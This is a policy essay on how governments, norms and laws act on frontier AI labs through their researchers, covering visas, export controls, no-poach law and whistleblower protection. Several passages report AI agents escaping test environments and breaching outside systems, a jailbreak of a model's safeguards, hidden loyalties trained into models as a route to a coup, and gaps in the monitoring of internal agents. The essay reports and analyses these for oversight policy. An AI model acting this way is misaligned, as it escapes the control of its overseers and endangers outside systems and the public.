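On 22 October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release, lists supporters ranging from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

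None of the signatories promised to stop doing anything. A researcher could sign the statement and keep making models more capable without breaking their word, because it calls for a rule that would bind everyone. Researchers who believe that one lab's restraint only gives another lab the lead have good reason to prefer a law to a personal sacrifice. The statement might still add to the pressure for such a law, but it takes no labour away from the labs.

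The October 2025 Superintelligence Statement had little support inside the AI labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found six current staff among the signers at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. It found none at Meta, xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The only lab leader who signed was Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if all fifteen staff had resigned, they could not have slowed three labs with thousands of employees. The low number doesn't prove that the other employees were unconcerned, as 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a milder request for ways to slow down together. Staff may find it much easier to ask for an option to slow down than to call for a ban on what their employer is trying to build.

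### Should safety-minded people take lab jobs?

Many of the people most worried about AI have had to decide whether to work for the companies building it, and no norm has settled the question. Joe Rogero's answer in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025) is always "No". Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted. He argues that a lab's main product is faster progress towards machines that nobody knows how to control, and that most safety research done there either makes the next model more marketable or serves as an excuse to continue. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models safer, and it made chatbots commercially successful.

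80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their careers, comes to a more divided verdict in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It recommends avoiding jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI progress, but thinks some posts in safety, security and policy may be among the most useful anywhere. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, goes further in defence of joining. He agrees that holding back AI capabilities is extremely important, but thinks somebody must also learn how to make the systems safe, and that labs are well placed to do this. He is not certain that Anthropic does more good than harm, but was ready to join as long as his own work there did good. He published a long justification with a list of objections, which suggests that the norm against lab jobs has some social force even though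 it didn't stop him.

The usual reply to Rogero is that somebody else will take the job and will probably worry less about safety. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because a lab makes its offer to the candidate it expects to do the work best, so the runner-up would presumably do it less well. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. Rogero argues instead that the reply assumes the person taking the job is no better than whoever the lab would otherwise hire, would improve safety, and has nothing more useful to do elsewhere. He concedes that the first assumption may well be true.

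Much of this dispute is about how hard good researchers are to replace, because refusing to do the work slows a lab only if the lab can't easily find someone else to do it. Refusing can also remove internal critics. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers take catastrophic risks seriously and half of those leave. The lab has lost 5% of its researchers but half of its internal critics. It can hire enough people to make up the 5%, but it has no particular reason to look for new critics. As researchers become easier to replace, the case for a refusal norm as a way to slow progress gets weaker, though someone who thinks the work is wrong still has a reason not to do it.

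The evidence is thin, and most of it comes from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work there on governance, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). The company kept releasing more capable models, which counts against the idea that such departures slow a lab, although losing safety staff should slow it least. Some of those who left gained influence elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*.

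At Anthropic, agreement with the warnings has not led to mass resignations. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with parts of the warning but stayed. Fortune (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A norm that does not lead someone with that belief to leave is unlikely to keep many less worried people away.

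### What labs pay for scarce people

Salaries offer a way to check how scarce leading AI researchers are without relying on anyone's views about AI risk. In the summer of 2025, as Meta assembled a new lab to pursue superintelligence, reports spread that it was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* ("For AI talent's sky-high pay, the buyers' ledgers set the price"), recounts what followed. Sam Altman and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Mann called the price cheap next to the value created. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped different kinds of pay together. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning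 down half as much.

A career norm has to compete with sums like these, but they do not show that a lab would stop functioning without the researcher it is bidding for. The same article argues that buyers pay according to what they would lose if a rival got the researcher. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, and $100 million is about one seven-thousandth of that. A failed training run can waste millions, so someone who prevents one is worth a great deal even if the lab could manage without them.

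Nor does the money keep researchers from leaving. According to a count cited by 宁明亮Seerning, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. A company that can replace researchers that quickly has little to fear from scattered resignations, though the count doesn't show whether the new hires were as good as the people who left. Researchers who move to a competitor keep working in the field and bring what their old lab learned from its failures, so these moves may speed the field up. Over the same period, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. The refusal norm has clearly not left it short of staff, although worried researchers probably object to Anthropic less than to its rivals.

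The 2026 evidence on pay comes mostly from China and is mixed. 华尔街见闻 reports rises at every level. Ordinary researchers at large companies now regard 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000) as the least they would accept, up from 1 million the year before, and doctoral interns on core projects can earn 5,000 yuan a day. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top annual packages at 20 million yuan. Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, sees a reversal. In 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026) ("Former ByteDance and Meituan recruiting chief: 100 million yuan a year for top model talent is 'not expensive'"), he says that some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at the best labs now struggle to get an interview. He thinks people who can open up a new direction are still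 scarce, but that even the top 100 specialists in foundation models are in oversupply.

Both accounts can be true. According to a recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews, only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. If each wants about ten people to lead it, they need about 120, fewer than the 200 on the headhunter's list. Researchers lose bargaining power when fewer companies compete to hire them, whether or not AI can do their jobs. Wei also expects automation to matter, because he thinks AI is widening the gap between the best people and the rest. These are recruiters' impressions, and Wei now runs an AI start-up, so his advice that surplus researchers should move into AI applications is in his own interest.

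Automating AI research would weaken researchers' pledges by leaving fewer people whose refusal would hurt a lab. Those few would also have the most to lose by refusing.

### Why labs cannot agree on whom to hire

Companies that bid against one another for the same researchers have an interest in agreeing to stop. A lab worried about safety might also ask its rivals not to recruit for a dangerous line of research, or not to hire away the staff of a lab that had paused. American antitrust law makes both kinds of agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Employers compete for workers, so a promise not to recruit each other's staff, known as a no-poach agreement, can break the law just as a price-fixing agreement between shops can.

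In 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled and promised to end the practice. About 64,000 workers then sued for the wages they believed they had lost. A judge rejected the first proposed settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and in 2015 approved one for $415 million. According to emails released in the case, Steve Jobs warned Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one member of an Apple team would mean war.

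In 2016 the government announced that it would treat plain no-poach agreements as crimes, but it has done poorly in court since then. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, and in 2023 a judge acquitted six aerospace managers before their case reached the jury. Civil suits are still a serious threat. The law can allow limits on hiring that are reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, such as a research partnership. A bare agreement to employ fewer people so that AI progresses more slowly would be hard to fit into that exception, however good the motive, and labs that wanted one would be wise to get the government's approval first.

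Antitrust law gives employees more freedom to coordinate than it gives their employers. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce, and courts generally exempt workers who act together over pay and conditions. It is less clear how far the exemption would protect workers who jointly refuse work over AI safety.

The ban on no-poach agreements also helps staff who want to pressure their own company. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft was free to offer all of them a job. If the two companies had promised not to hire each other's employees, the board could have waited out the threat.

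## Immigration rules and limits on whom researchers may work for

Companies that agree among themselves to hire fewer people risk a lawsuit, but a government can limit their hiring by law. Governments attract researchers to their own labs with visas and residence permits, and keep researchers from rivals by forbidding people to work for those rivals or to leave the country. A government that makes visas scarce or expensive can also slow its own country's labs, intentionally or not, by keeping out people they would have hired.

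Limited coverage is the main weakness of pledges, but it is much less of a problem for immigration rules and employment limits, because they bind everyone under the government's jurisdiction. Their main weakness is usually delay.

### How the United States admits AI researchers

The H-1B is the most common US work visa for foreign engineers. An employer sponsors the worker, who needs specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts three years, and the holder can usually extend it for three more. Congress caps it at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. AI companies, unlike universities, are subject to the cap, so they have to enter their candidates in a lottery each March. Those selected can start work in October.

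Well-known researchers can instead qualify for the O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no cap or lottery. An employer can apply at any time and pay extra for a decision within about three weeks. An applicant without a major prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work and earning a high salary. A researcher with a few well-cited papers who reviews for conferences and has a job offer from a lab can often meet these three.

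Both of those visas are temporary. The EB-1 category leads to permanent residence (a green card). People of extraordinary ability can apply for it themselves, while other outstanding researchers need an employer to apply for them. The law generally limits each country to about 7% of employment-based green cards, so applicants born in China or India, where many AI researchers come from, wait for years.

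The H-1B lottery changed on 27 February 2026. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the government now enters a candidate four times if the job pays at the highest of four wage levels, and only once if it pays at the lowest. The firm expects companies to hire far fewer international students straight from university. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that a top-level candidate would have about a 61% chance of selection in a given year and a bottom-level candidate about 15%, compared with about 30% for everyone before the change. If the new odds held for three years, a top-level candidate who entered every year would have a 6% chance of losing all three lotteries, and a bottom-level candidate a 61% chance.

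Frontier labs pay far above the top wage level for most engineering jobs, so this reform helps them at the expense of employers who pay less. That makes it a very poor way to slow frontier research, although slowing research was never its stated aim.

### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump went further and ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker living outside the United States. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) imposed the payment for twelve months from 21 September and allowed exceptions, including for whole companies. An H-1B had previously cost an employer roughly $2,000 to $5,000 (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The order exempted ordinary renewals and generally exempted people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs.

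The $100,000 payment is a serious obstacle for a start-up that wants to hire an engineer at $150,000 a year, but it is small for a frontier lab. It equals 2% of one year's pay for a researcher on the $5 million packages that Brookings described. A lab that made 200 such hires would spend $20 million on the payments, a fraction of the cost of a large training run. The lab could also avoid the payment by applying for an O-1 visa.

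Courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose the payment. The National Law Review lists three cases. In December 2025, a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the government, holding that the president has authority over the entry of foreigners. On 8 June 2026, a judge in Massachusetts struck down the payment in a challenge by twenty states, finding that it worked as a tax Congress had not authorised and that the government had skipped the required rulemaking procedure. On 24 July, the appeals court in Boston declined to suspend that ruling while the government appeals. The third case, in California, was still pending.

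On 25 August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts against the cap, including petitions for people already in the country. Brown University (2026) warned that this would affect recent graduates looking for jobs with capped employers, the group the 2025 order had mostly spared. On 18 September Trump extended that order for another year, although the government could not enforce it. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the renewal as one of several new restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners. As of late September 2026, employers were not paying the $100,000 fee, but those planning to hire abroad could not be sure how long that would last.

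Visa rules control where researchers work better than they control whom they work for, because companies can move jobs abroad. Pavithran reports that some big users of H-1Bs, including Google's parent Alphabet, have expanded in India as the rules changed. A researcher who cannot get an American visa can therefore still work for an American lab from Bangalore or London, though probably a little less effectively.

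### Where leading researchers come from and whether they stay

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, produced the best-known figures on the origins of AI researchers. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. It treated the country where a researcher earned a first degree as the country of origin. Of the 2022 researchers working at American institutions, 37% had earned that degree in the United States and 38% in China, so nearly two-thirds had earned it abroad.

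This measure probably understates the foreign-born share, since someone who immigrated as a child and went to an American university counts as American. It also covers only people who publish. Frontier labs leave much of their most valuable work unpublished, and many NeurIPS authors are still students, so the proportions inside OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up 100 researchers from MacroPolo's first sample, drawn from the 2019 conference, who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, an average loss of about 2.3% a year. The loss was low even though those years included a pandemic and a Justice Department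 campaign against Chinese economic espionage that frightened many Chinese academics. However, the sample is small, and nearly all of the period came before the $100,000 payment.

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022), a larger study by Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University, found a similar result for science as a whole. It used a government survey of people with doctorates. Of the foreign students who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015, 77% still lived there in February 2017, as did 90% of the Chinese graduates.

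These studies follow people who had already come to the United States, but the bigger change may be in how many never do. In MacroPolo's data, the share of NeurIPS authors working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, examined about 200 authors of papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, so American visa policy could not have kept them in the United States. China is also competing for foreigners. On 1 October 2025, ten days after the American payment took effect, it introduced the K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without an employer's sponsorship.

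### Barring Americans from Chinese chip plants

The United States has also used its authority over its own people to deny China their skills. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department published export controls best known for restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. One provision barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of chips at Chinese plants that made advanced ones, unless they had a licence. US persons include citizens, green-card holders and anyone physically in the United States. Support included servicing equipment and arranging shipments. Advanced chips were logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, working-memory chips of 18 nanometres or less, and storage chips with 128 layers or more.

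The provision took effect on 12 October, five days after publication, and companies reacted at once. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the memory-chip maker YMTC, and the *Financial Times* reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to leave their jobs or risk legal penalties.

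Many Americans in the Chinese chip industry waited for legal advice, and a widely shared post exaggerated when it claimed that all of them had resigned overnight. The Commerce Department soon explained that it did not mean the rule to cover clerical work, and in 2023 it exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries. Some people could also avoid the rule by changing their citizenship. The 2024 annual report of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese national, though he had been an American citizen.

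It is hard to tell how much losing these people hurt Chinese chipmakers, because the same controls also cut off their supply of machines. They still made advanced chips, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had been making chips of that class since before the rule, and the engineer most often credited with its progress, Liang Mong Song, is Taiwanese, so the rule did not apply to him.

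The case shows that a government can withdraw skilled people from foreign companies within a week. The United States could do this because many founders and managers of Chinese chip companies had spent decades in Silicon Valley and become Americans. Most of DeepSeek's researchers have not done so. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, but a ban on working for Chinese labs would remove few of the people who build DeepSeek's models.

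### Chinese limits on travel

China has more researchers of its own to retain. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China, as China believes happened when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018. The following month *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

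Both reports relied on unnamed sources and describe guidance and company practice, not a published law, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the limits cover. The limits probably make it harder for foreign labs to recruit, since a researcher who cannot attend an interview or a conference abroad gets fewer offers. They may also discourage the people China wants back, since a Chinese researcher in California who hears that colleagues at home have had to give up their passports has a reason to stay.

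### Years for visas, days for prohibitions

How long each measure takes to affect AI research depends mainly on whether it changes how many researchers exist or only where existing ones may work. An American doctorate in computer science takes about five or six years. If a new graduate then needs three years at a lab before leading important experiments, a doctoral student who arrives on a more generous visa in autumn 2026 would reach that point in 2034 or 2035. An undergraduate who arrives then would reach it close to 2039.

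Restrictions on H-1Bs have an effect sooner, but it can still be delayed. Foreign graduates in science and engineering have been able to work for up to three years on the permission attached to their student visas, so a graduate who keeps losing the H-1B lottery may not have to leave until the third year ends.

| Measure | What has to happen first | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| More student visas for undergraduates | A first degree, a doctorate and three years of experience | 12 to 13 years |
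| More student visas for doctoral students | A doctorate and three years of experience | 8 to 9 years |
| Fewer H-1Bs for new graduates | Their work permission runs out | Up to 3 years |
| An H-1B for an experienced researcher abroad | Registration in March, start in October | 7 months |
| An O-1 for an experienced researcher abroad | Paperwork and a fast decision | 1 to 3 months |
| The 2022 rule on US persons | Publication and a short notice period | 5 days |

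A student visa policy adopted now therefore relies on labs still needing many human researchers in the mid-2030s. If AI systems are doing most of the research by then, labs won't need the people whom more generous visas brought in or stricter ones kept out. The fast measures don't depend on future demand for researchers, but they can only move or remove existing ones.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

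In June 2026 the American government used a still faster lever, this time on AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees.

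Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening, while other Claude models stayed available. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case also getting it to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials considered the model a potential cyber weapon. Anthropic disagreed, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people over something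 they could already do with competing models. The lever was powerful because it was fast, but that speed also meant the government did not have to settle the facts first.

The legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence for some export without any public procedure. To reach people inside the United States, it relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a customer's question releases any technology, because the customer never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on the answers. But a determined engineer can also partly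 reconstruct a program's original code from its machine-readable form, and the regulations do not treat releasing that form as a deemed export.

The argument is different for Anthropic's own staff, some of whom work directly with the weights. The essay accepts that giving a foreign national access to the weights is probably a release. The government's case was therefore stronger against the lab's foreign researchers than against the customers whose loss of access made the news.

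The order controlled a model, but it was also partly a talent-based lever, because it applied to people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. A researcher with an EB-1 green card could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5, while a colleague on an H-1B or O-1 could not. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would in time make it much harder for American labs to hire foreign talent. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Carnegie figures provide no evidence that these researchers leave so readily, but the figures predate any government attempt to bar them from their employers' best models.

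Automation changes the force of the order's two halves differently. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals. If they use the newest model for most of their work, barring them from it hurts the lab far more than it would have in 2022, when they wrote their own code. Later, if 20 people can supervise the agents that do the research, the lab can give all 20 posts to citizens and green-card holders, and the rule barely affects it. An order that stopped the lab from running the model at all would keep gaining force, because the model would by then be doing the research.

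The June order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, or its American staff from using the current one. It hurt the company mainly through its customers and investors, and it came just after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

The government partly relented on 26 June. It let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about misuse and computing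 power for joint research, though some of this continued work already under way.

The government could act this way because Anthropic kept the models on servers it controlled. The government could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. It also had to learn of the problem, which it did only because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a company researcher's findings.

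## Whistleblowers and other insiders who can object

Amazon's researchers were able to find a way around Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic had released the model. Outsiders can't test a model that only a lab's own staff and agents use, or read the instructions the lab's leaders give those agents. Regulators and the public usually learn about such models and instructions only when an insider tells them.

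To blow the whistle, a person has to see something wrong, understand it and dare to report it. Staff can lose the chance to do this even if they remain hard to replace. Suppose a lab depends on three researchers to choose its experiments. It will hesitate to dismiss any of them, and together they could stall its work by leaving. But if agents alter a model's training data on an executive's orders, and the researchers read only a weekly summary that omits the change, they can't report it.

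### The OpenAI agreements and the right to warn

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to the opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

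In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help. Those laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

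The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies have some reason to resist the last request, because it would let a single employee decide that the other channels had failed and make a trade secret public.

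### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law written for insiders at frontier labs. The table compares SB 53 with the main federal proposal, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced in June 2026, and with the European Union's whistleblower directive.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
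|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees |
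| Grassley–Coons amendment, not yet law | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | The company or the government | Reinstatement, back pay and damages, with no forced arbitration |
| EU directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities or, under some conditions, the public | Compensation, and the employer must prove that it did not retaliate |

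SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, and its special protections do not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a danger. It does require the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

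The act also helps employees prove retaliation, which is often the hardest part of such a case. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to how the company treated them, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case where this could matter. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and SB 53 would probably not have covered her warning, because the harm she feared was not a catastrophe as the act defines it.

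The federal proposal would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. Grassley introduced his bill in May 2025. He and Coons then offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. By mid-October 2026, AI employees still had no federal protection of their own. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

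The European directive protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive's main limitation is that employees would find it hard to rely on in California and London, where the leading labs do most of their research.

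Automation could reduce the number of people SB 53 protects without any change to its text. The act protects people whose job is to assess risk, so if a lab gave most of that work to AI agents and kept five human supervisors, the act would protect only those five.

### Fewer people, fewer witnesses

Suppose 100 people at a lab would notice a particular kind of wrongdoing, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten people the chance falls to 18%, and with five to about 10%. Real colleagues influence one another, and leaders who need only five people can choose the five they trust most, so the chance for a very small team is probably even lower.

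Chan and colleagues point out that a smaller staff also has less time to check the research. The people who remain may no longer know the systems well enough to spot errors.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power illegally has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse or expose the plan. AI could remove that need in several ways. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person. A small group could keep AI capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design, to itself. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt. Lab researchers matter most for preventing this last route, because someone has to train the loyalty in during the model's development, when researchers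 might notice it.

Even if no one intended it, a lab could lose the insiders who might report misconduct. An executive who cut staff only to save money would still make the company easier for a less scrupulous successor, or a government, to take over.

Anthropic's research staff has grown quickly, so the number of potential witnesses there has not fallen so far. But the work done by its agents has grown faster than its staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Junior technical posts also became a smaller share of its hiring. Senior staff know more, but they usually have more equity to lose by speaking out.

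An insider's warning can also have an effect without revealing secrets. In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could threaten human existence, and the news spread widely online. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The resignation was not the only reason for the companies' moves, since they had also disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems during testing. Still, people listened to the warning because it came from someone who had seen the work.

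### How much reaches a human reader

Agents' logs can make up for missing witnesses only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents, and includes Anthropic's own. 박 (2026) summarises the results for August 2026 in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* ("Anthropic publishes three measures of the pace of AI development inside the company"). Automated monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

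About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone. If that many worked around the clock, people reviewed about one case for every 100,000 hours of agent work. Even if they worked only 40 hours a week, it would be one case for every 24,000 hours.

Fifty reviews a week may be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the cases that matter. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors miss misbehaviour. According to the Korean summary, outside verification would require, among other things, this detection rate and independent attempts to get past the monitors.

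Anthropic employees can no longer realistically read everything their AI agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to do so. Staff have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow, so what a potential whistleblower sees increasingly depends on what those tools display.

Monitoring of this kind can also miss wrongdoing that a whistleblower might report. Engineers design monitors mainly to catch agents that do something they shouldn't, so an agent that faithfully carries out an executive's improper order might not set off an alarm. The executive might also control who sees the alarms.

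### Insiders who no longer understand the work

People who see an agent's work may still not understand it well enough to object. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks from lab staff. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models, and admitted to barely looking at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the first one's output, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing.

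Such remarks come from people who chose to post or volunteer them, so Bodkin and colleagues also looked for a trend in public data. They compared code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations between early 2024 and the first half of 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate where the researchers could detect AI use, and to 46% where they couldn't. Multiplying these figures suggests reviewers were writing roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

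Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The decline in review was steeper among accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, where the share fell from about half to below 30%. Open-source volunteers work differently from staff at a frontier lab, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. The data show reviewers paying less attention, which makes a loss of understanding likely, but they do not measure understanding.

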